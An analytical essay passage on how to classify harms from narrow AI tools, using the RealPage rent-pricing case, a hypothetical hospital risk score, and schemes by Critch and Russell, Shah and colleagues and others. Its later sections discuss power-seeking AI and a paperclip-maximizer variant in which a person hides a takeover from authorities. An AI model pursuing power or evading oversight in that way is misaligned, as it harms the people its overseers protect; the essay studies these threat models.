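The leading American case is about such a hub, RealPage, the largest provider of commercial rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the models behind RealPage's main product. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment, and two others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew. The software uses these predictions, among other inputs, to recommend a rent. On its own, each model is an ordinary narrow optimizer.

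The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025. It alleged that the software ran on private data from competing landlords, including signed leases and renewal offers. It also alleged that rules called "guardrails" overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up, and that competing landlords discussed pricing at meetings for users of the software. According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew that the software would align the landlords' prices, and explained this with the saying that a rising tide raises all ships. *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (The MortgagePoint, 2025) quotes RealPage's lawyer as saying that the company's use of private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

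The two sides settled in November 2025. RealPage agreed that, with limited exceptions, its software would not use competitors' private data when recommending a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and not from active leases. RealPage may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, thought landlords could carry on mostly as before.

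North Carolina is still pursuing its own claims, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. In October 2026, a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026). Realtid's Swedish report on the decision, *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, puts the number of companies at 41 and adds that the renters' case against RealPage itself continues.

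None of these settlements establishes that the software raised rents. RealPage and the government agreed to theirs without a trial or any admission, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states. The landlords who settled with renters also deny wrongdoing, and the renters' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), acknowledge in their notice to renters that the court has not decided who is right.

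If the government's account is correct, people designed RealPage's software to align rents and the landlords who signed up knew it, which looks more like unethical use than structural harm. The structural reading better fits a landlord who bought the software to fill empty apartments, followed its recommendations and never went to a meeting. That landlord could cancel the licence with little effect on rents across the city.

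### Ten sellers and one vendor

A hypothetical market shows what it means to say that one actor makes no difference. Ten sellers use the same vendor's pricing software. The price is 100 if six or fewer sellers use such software and 110 if seven or more do. The but-for test is whether the harm, here the extra 10, would have happened without a given actor's contribution.

| What changes | Sellers using such software | Price |
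|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 110 |
| One seller stops | 9 | 110 |
| Three sellers stop | 7 | 110 |
| Four sellers stop | 6 | 100 |
| The vendor withdraws | 0 | 100 |
| The vendor withdraws and a rival signs up at least seven sellers | 7 or more | 110 |

If any one of the ten sellers had been absent, the price would still have been 110. The same is true of the vendor only if a rival would have taken its place. Otherwise, the vendor made a difference even though no single seller did. Anyone who calls a harm structural because no single actor made a difference therefore has to specify which actors they counted.

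The sellers' excuse also depends on having three more users than the price rise requires. If only seven sellers used the software, any of them could bring the price back to 100 by stopping. The small German markets are like this, because margins rose there only when every station had adopted the software. The excuse would also fail if there were no threshold and each additional user raised the price by 1, because every seller would then add a little to what customers pay. The threshold of seven in ten is arbitrary. North Carolina's attorney general claimed that RealPage harmed renters, though landlords allegedly used it for only about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in three metropolitan areas.

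The test also doesn't measure how much the sellers contribute as a group. Removing any one of the ten would not change the price, but removing all of them would make it 100, so together they account for the whole difference between the actual price and 100.

The last row of the table raises the same question as the case of the Uber engineers, which is whether somebody else would have done the same thing in the vendor's place. If a rival vendor is ready with a similar product, the original vendor makes no more difference than a seller does. The harm then arises because sellers want such software and somebody will supply it. The government alleged that other companies could not compete with RealPage unless they made similar data-sharing agreements with landlords. If so, RealPage would be hard to replace quickly, but any company that replaced it would have reason to behave the same way.

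A settlement with one vendor does not bind its rivals, which is a reason to prefer general rules, such as the laws on rent-setting software that the governors of California and New York signed in October 2025. Philadelphia and Seattle have also passed ordinances against setting rents this way.

### A category or a way of looking

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that "structural" primarily describes a perspective, not a type of harm. Taking this perspective means asking how incentives made people more likely to do something harmful, even if they were competent and meant well. One can ask this about accidents and misuse too. The Uber crash involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives. If researchers release a language model because their careers depend on publishing, and somebody else uses it to spread misinformation, that is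 misuse, but incentives helped cause it.

If any risk can be looked at from a structural perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. It still makes sense to ask how important incentives are in a particular case, or how much changing them would reduce the risk.

Their examples complicate the position. They say that nuclear instability, the erosion of privacy and the growth of monopolies need not involve malice or incompetence. These harms would then be neither misuse nor accident, so a complete set of categories would need a third. Clarke and Whittlestone allow that it can be useful to talk about risks that arise mostly from structural factors. In a later comment, one of them was less keen on this, because "mostly" is unclear and harms often come from a mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and incentives.

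The term "structural risk" has no settled usage. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) uses it in the same passage both for a kind of risk, which includes the paper's own subject, and for a perspective one can take.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, accepts that structure may be clearer as a perspective but still offers a classification, based on what came first. In cases with "antecedent structural causes", social conditions lead to a dangerous use of AI, as when competition pushes a company to release a system before testing it properly. In cases with "antecedent AI system causes", the technology changes social conditions, as many people believe social media algorithms have done to politics. These categories roughly match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions. Kilian adds "deleterious feedback loops", such as a race in which companies hurry to keep up with competitors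 while governments spend more to keep up with other governments. He traces all of these to trust, power and incentives, at levels from the individual to the whole world.

RealPage fits every category in Kilian's classification. Landlords wanted more revenue before the software existed, and the software then changed how they competed. According to the government, there was also a feedback loop, because each new landlord brought more private data, which made it harder for other vendors to compete. Kilian admits that his classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". It is more useful for tracing how a harm develops, and where somebody might interrupt it, than for assigning the harm to a single category.

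### Whether every harm becomes structural

Kilian's examples of AI system causes include the drug-design software that Ekins and Urbina set to look for toxic molecules. He includes it because tools like this lower the barriers for anyone who wants a weapon. They do, but using the software to poison someone would also be a very clear case of misuse. Kilian thinks that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and Krueger believes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". If "structural" covers both the poisoner and the nuclear stand-off, it is unclear what it excludes.

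A loose definition of structural risk excludes almost nothing, because some incentive lies behind nearly everything people do, so nearly every harm has structural causes. This isn't a problem for Clarke and Whittlestone, who treat structural risk as a perspective, and a perspective is supposed to apply widely. One can look for the structural causes of any harm without implying that they matter much in every case. But this breadth is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count structural harms or put them in a separate category.

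A stricter definition, based on an assumption Zwetsloot and Dafoe make, is that a risk is structural only if it would stay about the same after one agent changed its behaviour. The poisoning is not structural by this definition, because nobody would have died without the poisoner. The harm from the hiring model is not structural either if the employer could have chosen a better target. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give accidental algorithmic bias as an example of a problem suitable for single companies to work on.

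But the strict definition also rules out several standard examples. The Uber crash qualifies only if other engineers would have switched off the brake too. The German markets don't qualify where every station's adoption was necessary for the harm, and RealPage doesn't qualify if no other vendor would have taken its place. Even the example of the generals is doubtful, because either general could prevent the mutual destruction by surrendering.

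The strict definition leaves out cases like the generals', where each person could make a difference, but only by losing the war. A situation can therefore produce harm by making one person's restraint useless, as with the ten sellers, or by heavily penalizing it, as with the generals. Both are matters of degree. In the made-up market, four sellers would have to stop together to make a difference, or one vendor would have to stop. At Uber, a few engineers could have prevented the crash, at some risk to their jobs. A petrol station that kept its old way of setting prices would have given up some extra profit. Incentives help explain what both the general and the station owner do, but they are a much better excuse for the general.

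## The view that harms should be sorted by responsibility or remedy

Critics can argue that misuse, accident and structural risk are hard to apply because each term is based on a different question. "Misuse" mostly describes what a person wanted. "Structural risk" means that nobody acting alone could have prevented the harm, which bears on whether anyone has a good excuse. "Accident" usually suggests that the harm arose in a system that misbehaved. All three questions apply to every harm, so many harms seem to belong to two categories or to none.

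### A hospital that ignored a warning

An invented case shows the problem. A hospital buys software that predicts how likely each patient is to need emergency care within thirty days of going home. Every week, nurses phone the fifty patients with the highest scores. The model relies on records of past visits, so it underestimates the risk for people who have recently moved to the area and have few records. An analyst warns the managers, but they use the score anyway because it works well for everyone else and replacing it would take a year. A newcomer with a serious infection gets a low score and no call, and she dies. Before the hospital bought the software, the nurses chose whom to phone, and they would probably have phoned her.

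Nobody wanted this death, the managers could have prevented it, and it arose from a wrong prediction. Any one of these facts could change without the other two. If the managers had picked this score because they wanted to harm newcomers, the software would have made the same prediction. If an insurer had paid only hospitals that used the score, a hospital that refused might have had to close, and its managers could have done little on their own. If the predictions had been right but the nurses had read the list upside down, the harm would have come from the nurses' use of the score and not from the model.

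The answers aren't completely independent, because a person who wants a harm and causes it could usually have prevented it by doing nothing. But a person who could have prevented a harm may not have wanted it, as was true of the managers and this death. Krueger's objection that a known side effect is not an accident applies to them too.

### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms by accountability. They ask whose actions led to a harm, whether those people formed a single group and whether they acted deliberately. They borrowed the form from fault trees, the diagrams with which safety engineers check that they have covered every way a system can fail. At each branch of a fault tree the possible answers cover all cases, so every failure ends up somewhere. Their tree has five questions about the people who created the technology:

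| Question about the creators | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
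| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the harm is classed as state weaponization. Critch and Russell admit that covering every case is easy, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also do so without being useful. They think a scheme is useful only if people can use it to identify new risks or helpful interventions.

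The split between misuse and accident has no type for wilful indifference, where creators let widespread harm happen as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a story about what is in effect a narrow optimizer. A company uses an automated system to try out different settings of its product and keep those that attract more users. The system gains users by getting people to cause each other problems that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. An outside auditor can't make sense of the system and finds no fault. Nobody wanted to hurt the users, but after the complaints it would be strange to call the harm an accident.

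Diffusion of responsibility is close to structural risk, and Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe when they introduce it. One example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell ask about diffusion of responsibility first because a group of creators with different aims may not have a single intention, which an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had assumed.

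Asking first whether a single group was accountable has a drawback. If the answer is no, the sorting stops before anyone asks what the people involved knew. Ten sellers who all understand that their pricing software raises prices are then put in the same type as ten who have no idea.

The hospital doesn't fit the tree easily. Critch and Russell cover only harm to society as a whole, including harm to individuals if it is widespread enough, so one death would not qualify. Suppose hundreds of hospitals did the same thing. The tree's questions are about creators, and the vendor that created the score may never have expected it to do serious harm, which makes the deaths "worse than expected". The tree covers the managers who had the analyst's memo only if we ask the same questions about the buyer. Then the answer is wilful indifference, which seems right. Asking about the buyer is an easy change,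 and an important one for narrow tools, because the organization using the tool has often bought it from someone else.

### What the managers knew

Criminal law has a more precise vocabulary for states of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a template for state legislatures, distinguishes four grades of fault. People cause a result *purposely* if causing it is their conscious object, and *knowingly* if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They cause it *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

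The difference between recklessness and negligence is awareness of the risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of someone driving with shoddy brakes, who is reckless if they know about the brakes and negligent if they don't but should. This difference can decide whether there was a crime. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), recklessness is frequently the minimum that a criminal offence requires, while civil law deals with most harm from negligence.

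The hospital managers' culpability depends on what they learned from the analyst's memo. If the analyst told them only that the score was less reliable for newcomers, they knowingly took a risk, and they were reckless if it was substantial and unjustifiable. If the analyst estimated that the score would miss thirty seriously ill newcomers a year, they could be practically certain that some would come to harm, although they couldn't know which ones. That looks more like knowledge than recklessness. If they never opened the memo, they were negligent at most.

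Much depends on whether the risk was "unjustifiable". The managers could reply that the score, despite its flaw, led nurses to more seriously ill patients than the old method did. This is a serious defence, but the managers could also have told the nurses to phone every newcomer. If that meant only a few extra calls a week, the risk is hard to justify. The law has no formula for such judgements. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* notes that driving 30 miles an hour over the limit is reckless and that 15 over is a hard case, and it offers no general rule for developers either.

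The grades describe people's states of mind, and the software has none. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if liability depends on intention and a program does the work, its users could escape liability, perhaps leaving nobody liable. They propose that the law treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions. "Agent" here has its legal meaning, someone or something that acts on another's behalf, and doesn't imply that the program chooses anything. Where a legal rule requires intention, courts would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who design and use the program would have to meet an objective standard, usually reasonable care, whatever they had in mind.

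Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a person with a program. On that principle, the hospital would owe newcomers the same care as if a nurse had drawn up the list. If the nurse had been told she was overlooking newcomers and carried on as before, following her usual method would be a poor excuse. Ayres and Balkin also point out that, under ordinary product liability, a warning does not excuse a failure to take reasonable care over the design, so a vendor that disclosed the flaw might still have had a duty to fix it.

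Their detailed examples are about language models that defame people or infringe copyright, so applying their argument to a hospital readmission score extends it. The extension is fairly safe, because the argument depends on the program's lack of intentions, and a readmission score lacks them more obviously than a chatbot does. For autonomous AI agents, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead lists factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. It draws on experiments in which such agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, whereas a readmission score only computes one number per patient.

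An objective standard is simpler to apply than the four grades, but it ignores some of what they capture. Managers who read the memo and managers who merely should have asked for one would both owe the patient's family compensation. That is probably the right result for the family. It is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether these managers need training or should lose their jobs. (How much blame ordinary people would assign to them is a matter for experiments, not legal codes.)

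### Google DeepMind's grouping by remedy

Another approach is to sort harms by what would stop them from happening again, regardless of who is to blame. Shah and colleagues drew up their four areas of misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks by grouping harms that similar measures would address. They separate misuse from misalignment because defending a system against a hostile user takes different work from defending people against a hostile system. Mistakes involve no adversary and arise because the real world is complex. Structural risks are much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe described them, with the added condition that fixing one AI system would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues insist that this is "not a categorization". The areas overlap and leave gaps, and Shah and colleagues expect people to combine remedies in mixed cases.

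They define misuse as harm that a user causes on purpose *against the developer's intent*. By this definition, a poisoner who writes his own drug-design software isn't misusing it, because he is the developer. This is absurd as a description of wrongdoing, but it makes sense as a guide for a company protecting its own model, because the remedies for misuse are measures such as access restrictions and monitoring, which a developer can't usefully apply to himself.

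By elimination, the hospital's case falls under mistakes, in which a system's outputs cause harm without the system knowing that they will. It isn't misuse, because nobody told the software to cause harm, or misalignment, because the model has no information about what happens to the people it scores. It isn't structural either, because the managers could have prevented the death by themselves. The fit is a little loose, since a low score causes harm only when someone acts on it, while Shah and colleagues have in mind outputs that cause harm directly, such as those of an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a line it didn't know needed maintenance.

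They recommend four measures against mistakes: making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, adding automatic checks on their actions, and deploying them in stages. Some of these would help here. The vendor could retrain the model on records from other hospitals, or the hospital could try the score on one ward first. But the hospital had already found the flaw. It lacked something to make the managers act on what they knew, such as a regulator with the power to intervene or the prospect of a lawsuit.

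This is a problem for anyone who applies Shah and colleagues' four categories (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) to narrow tools. Their technical programme addresses misuse and misalignment, and a narrow tool can't be misaligned in their sense. This isn't really a criticism of their paper, which is about harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They set mistakes aside because they believe ordinary safety engineering makes such severe harm from mistakes very unlikely, and structural risks because an AI developer can do much less about them.

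The people responsible for a harm can also be different from those who can remedy it. The managers may be at fault, while the vendor may be able to correct the model in a week. If the only concern is to prevent the next death, the vendor is the one to contact. But if managers elsewhere learn that the vendor always fixes the problem, they have less reason to read their analysts' memos.

### The MIT fields

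*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database from MIT, comes closest to keeping the questions separate. It collects risks from earlier schemes and labels each one in several fields. No field comes first, so answering one question doesn't prevent the others from being asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) summarizes the fields as who causes a risk (humans or AI systems), whether the outcome is intended, and when the risk emerges (in development or in deployment). Each field also has a third value, "other", which is used, for instance, where an earlier scheme left the intent unclear.

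The hospital case shows how coarse the answers are. The patient died after deployment, but the flaw entered the model during development. The model made the wrong prediction, but humans chose to rely on it, and "human" could mean the vendor, the managers or the nurses. The managers knew of the risk but did not want the death, and no value in the intent field describes that combination. "Intended" groups them with the poisoner, "unintended" groups them with the honest engineer who mistyped a formula, and "other" records only that the intent is unclear.

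The rows describe the same software and the same death and differ only in what the managers knew or wanted, which makes it easier to see how the schemes differ. The tree's questions are about the hospital, not the vendor.

| The managers | Critch and Russell | *Model Penal Code* | Shah and colleagues | *The AI risk repository*, intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| could not have known of the flaw | Worse than expected | No fault | Mistake | Unintended |
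| were grossly careless not to check | Worse than expected | Negligent | Mistake | Unintended |
| disregarded a serious, unjustified risk | Wilful indifference | Reckless | Mistake | Disputable |
| were practically certain of harm | Wilful indifference | Knowing | Mistake | Disputable |
| wanted newcomers to come to harm | Criminal or state weaponization | Purposeful | Misuse | Intended |

Only the legal grades change with every row, but that doesn't make them the best scheme for every purpose. "Mistake" covers the first four rows because the same fix to the model would have saved the patient in all of them. The tree's labels become strange in the last row, where a public hospital's conduct would count as "state weaponization", a type that Critch and Russell intended for war and law enforcement.

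### What 9,001 incidents can tell us

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied separate labels to real cases. They gathered 9,001 incidents, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, from three public databases. They mainly wanted to find out whether companies had told investors about such risks, so they focused on 1,901 incidents involving companies with filings from both before and after the incident.

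Two language models labelled the incidents according to a written codebook. One label records where the harm first arose. The *capability* layer covers errors, bias and failures in a system's own output. The *human interaction* layer covers harm that arises where people use or meet a system, including cases where somebody turns a working system against a victim. The *systemic* layer covers harm that arises in wider systems, such as labour markets. The counts were:

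| Layer where the harm arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1,107 | 58% |
| Human interaction | 472 | 25% |
| Systemic | 315 | 17% |

These add up to 1,894. Allmendinger and colleagues left out the other seven cases, in which a company had stopped mentioning the risk for unrelated reasons.

The second model independently coded a tenth of the incidents to test the labels. Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Over three runs, kappa was 0.73 to 0.80 for the layer and 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk. It therefore seems harder to agree on where a harm arose than on what kind of harm it was, even with written rules. Kappa was 0.66 to 0.84 for who had deployed the system, which matters for sorting harms by responsibility. A human coder who checked 100 incidents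 agreed well with the main model (kappa was 0.92 across the labels). Both models are versions of Anthropic's Claude, though, so they may make the same mistakes.

The codebook has a separate label for whether someone used the system for its intended purpose or misused it. A test of the three categories would need this label, but the paper gives neither counts nor agreement figures for it. The paper reports misuse only as part of a broad type of risk called "malicious actors and misuse", which makes up 43 per cent of all 9,001 incidents but only 8 per cent of the 1,901. Many of these incidents were excluded because nobody had identified an organization behind the system, so there were no filings to compare. The counts by layer therefore come from a sample with most of the misuse removed, and the share for human interaction would probably be larger in the full set.

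Under the codebook, the hospital's case would be a capability harm within the intended purpose, which covers harm from a system's errors when people use it as intended. Another label records whether a person reviews each decision before it takes effect, and nobody does if the nurses simply phone the top fifty. But the codebook has no label for what the hospital knew, so a hospital that had received a warning would get the same labels as one that hadn't.

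The results give some support to sorting harms by accountability. Companies' filings never mentioned the relevant type of risk for 44 per cent of capability incidents, compared with 58 per cent for human interaction and 60 per cent for systemic harms. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a risk mainly when somebody can make them pay for it. Harm to the public at large seldom gives any one person a claim.

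None of these figures is specific to narrow optimizers. The incidents include chatbots, fabricated videos and self-driving cars, and five large companies account for 76 per cent of the 1,901. The databases depend on press coverage, and a wrong score on a hospital ward seems less likely to make the news than a car crash. The International AI Safety Report 2026 doesn't fill the gap because it covers general-purpose AI. The incident data might help fill it. Allmendinger and colleagues also labelled what each system did, such as forecasting or ranking, and released their data, so someone could count the prediction tools separately.

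### The case for three rough categories

Defenders of broad categories can accept most of this and reply that they need a classification they can act on. In a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie divide AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, because knowing who or what is mainly responsible helps show where to intervene. They expect most real risks to combine several causes, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks in which many fitted no single category.

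This reply works for many purposes. Different people need to respond to a poisoner, a mistyped formula and a price war, and a rough label is enough to identify the right ones. Finer labels take longer to assign and, as the incident study shows, give people more to disagree about. An official with a week to respond may do better with three roughly accurate categories than with a finer set.

It works less well for the hospital. Grey and Segerie reserve misuse for deliberate harm and misalignment for systems that pursue the wrong goals. The hospital's decision fits neither category, and one hospital's bad decision is hardly systemic. They cover conduct like the hospital's in an additional list of "risk amplifiers", which includes accidents and companies that accept known risks when profits are at stake. So the rough scheme also needs extra headings, including one for people who know about a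 risk and proceed anyway.

A smaller change would be to keep the three categories and also ask what each party knew, and when. For the hospital, the analyst's memo would provide the answer. If the hospital had no warning, it mainly needs a better model, but if it had the memo and did nothing, a better model may not be enough because the hospital could ignore the next warning too.

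## The view that the person and the optimizer together are the misaligned agent

One view is that the misaligned agent is a *composite agent*, made up of the person and the optimizer. Suppose someone who wants to poison a rival but knows no chemistry buys a program that designs toxic molecules. The person is not very dangerous without the program, and neither is the program if nobody makes the molecules, but together they are a threat. The view would explain why buying software makes the person more dangerous. A difficulty for this view is that the person's goal already conflicted with the rival's before he bought the program.

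### Planning from a person, capability from a tool

Many arguments about AI catastrophe concern a single system that has all the capabilities it needs to cause one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for instance, worries about AI with three properties. It outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. And that model is accurate about what the system would gain from having power over people. Such a system could have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

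The strongest case for the composite view is that software can supply the capability while a person supplies the planning and awareness. The usual illustration of AI catastrophe is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and concludes that it should turn everything into paperclips, including people. In a modified version, the AI is superb at producing paperclips but can't plan strategically and has no model of its own position in the world. A person who wants power makes up for this by writing step-by-step plans that exploit what the software does well and by making the decisions that need judgement. He also hides the operation from the authorities and runs the software on a larger scale as his power grows. Everyone else ends up dead or powerless, as in the original story.

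Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a precedent for this division of labour. The worm had no goals. People spent years on planning and intelligence work, and the worm carried out sabotage that they could not easily have done by hand.

The paperclip version is less convincing, because it is unclear how skill at making paperclips would help anyone take over the world. The person would need software with a skill that brings power, and probably with many such skills. A narrow optimizer works in only one domain, so the argument applies to it only as far as that domain is dangerous. For example, a program that designs toxins might help someone carry out a poisoning, but it would not make that person a dictator.

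One objection is that the modified story changes nothing. If a person supplies the planning and the awareness, the combined system has all three properties, and so it simply is the kind of agent that Carlsmith describes. Defenders of the modified story can reply that the two cases differ in practice:

- *Preventability.* Police, treaties and access controls can stop people from misusing software, whereas preventing a machine from developing dangerous goals is an unsolved technical problem.
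- *Detectability.* A person who directs software has to send it instructions, read its results and move resources around. This leaves traces that a machine's internal computations might not.
- *Scale.* One person can direct only so many systems at once, and an autonomous system has no such limit.

These replies work unevenly for narrow optimizers. The reply about preventability works well, since everything Ekins and his colleagues proposed after their toxicity exercise was aimed at people. The one about detectability is weaker, because their software needed only a few hours and a poisoner working in private could run a similar search unnoticed. He would leave traces later, when he ordered chemicals. The reply about scale hardly helps with prediction models, because a recruiter who interviews everyone above a cut-off score needs no more thought to reject a million applicants than to reject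 a hundred.

The replies also undermine the composite view. All three differences exist because one member of the pair is a person with limited time whom others can deter or catch. That is a reason to consider the person and the tool separately when deciding what to do. The modified story gives good reason to think that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without being an agent, but it does not establish that the pair is an agent in addition to the person.

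Whether the person and the optimizer together are an agent depends on what counts as one. The blog post *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) describes one informal approach, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We treat something as an agent if we can predict it more easily by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. On this approach countries can be agents, so something made of several parts can be one. But the approach is very permissive, since it may sometimes be convenient to describe even a chess program this way. Two more precise accounts give a better idea of what the pair has that its members lack.

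### Whether the choice would change if its effects did

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes precise the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A company that sets a price to maximize its profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

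Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

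If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If somebody changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. The same happens if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25. A clockwork mouse that always went right would do equally well at first, but it would keep going right after the change because, unlike the real mouse, it doesn't choose right because of where that leads.

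Further experiments can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. It would still care about the cheese even if getting the cheese led to nothing else. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under fairly strong assumptions, experiments like these correctly identify who is making decisions and for what purpose. One assumption is that agents always choose what is best for them, given what others do.

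In some borderline cases, whether something counts as an agent under this definition depends on what one includes in the system. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

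To apply the test to the poisoner and his software, suppose the software searches for toxic molecules, and he then discovers that his intended victim is immune to every compound of the type it has proposed.

The program alone would propose the same molecules again, because its score contains no information about this victim. If somebody rewrote the scoring formula to reward low toxicity, the search would return different molecules. So a design program passes the test with respect to its score but fails it with respect to the victim's death, which is the effect that matters here.

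A trained prediction model doesn't pass even the limited version. If the market changed and the applicants whom the hiring model favours became poor at selling, it would continue to give them high scores. The learning algorithm would produce a different model from new records, so here too the test gives a different answer if it includes the process that made the model. (A model that automatically retrains on the results of its own decisions is a harder case.)

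The poisoner alone easily passes the test. If he learned of the immunity, he would look for another method or give up, but he couldn't design a new molecule.

When the victim turns out to be immune to one type of compound, the poisoner excludes that type from the search, runs the program again and gets a new candidate. The program alone would never have responded to the immunity, and the poisoner could not have responded by changing the molecule without the program. This is a better argument for a composite agent than the paperclip story because it identifies a specific ability that only the pair has, which is adapting the molecule to the victim.

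But it doesn't show that the pair has an aim of its own. The same would be true of the poisoner and a chemistry textbook he could follow, or the poisoner and a chemist who thought the work was for pest control. In each case the molecule changes because the poisoner wants the victim dead.

The definition also permits more than one way of counting agents. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with a *critic* that predicts the reward from each possible action and an *actor* that takes whichever action the critic rates highest. Their method finds two agents with different objectives, since the critic is rewarded for accuracy and the actor for following the critic. A less detailed diagram of the same system contains a single agent that tries to get rewards, and they consider this accurate too. It is a mistake to count the critic as an agent and treat the actor as part of the background,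 because then nothing in the system seems to be trying to affect the world, when the system as a whole clearly is.

Someone who audits a hiring model in isolation risks a similar mistake. The model only predicts sales, so if the auditor leaves out the recruiter who follows its scores, nobody appears to be deciding who gets a job. The auditor can avoid this by treating the recruiter and the model as one agent, or by treating the recruiter as an agent who uses the model.

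*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a deeper problem with the method of Kenton and colleagues, whose result can depend on how someone draws the diagram. The method relies on distinguishing events, such as the mouse's move, from the mechanisms behind them, such as the rule by which the mouse chooses, but Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without separate mechanisms, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper also describes the method as theoretical rather than practical. So it is risky to conclude that a composite agent exists merely because a diagram contains one.

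The definition is more useful for working out what someone wants. The employer who ignored the analyst's warning about the hiring model would accept a new version that predicted sales equally well without turning away parents. An employer who used sales figures as a pretext for excluding parents would look for another model. The software is the same in both cases, so the difference must be in what the employers want.

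### Whether the system recovers from disturbances

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* analyzes whole systems without assuming that any part of them is an agent. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders, together with their materials and plans, is an optimizing system, because if somebody removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. A computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate is another example, because it still arrives at 1.414 if somebody overwrites the estimate halfway through. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, since moving one changes where they all come to rest.

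By this definition, a design program on a running computer is an optimizing system, because the search would recover if somebody replaced its best candidates with random molecules. But its target is a high-scoring molecule in the computer's memory, and nothing in the computer moves towards anyone's death. A trained prediction model is usually not an optimizing system. Flint's essay gives the similar example of a neural network that identifies faces in images, which computes an answer in one pass and doesn't correct itself.

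The poisoner and his surroundings are an optimizing system, though not a robust one. He can find the victim's new address if the victim moves house, but he is stuck if his first poison fails. With the program, he can overcome more obstacles. If a supplier stops selling an ingredient, he can search for a molecule that doesn't need it. Flint similarly compares a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley with a ball that has a robot to help it. Both tend to reach the bottom, but the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.

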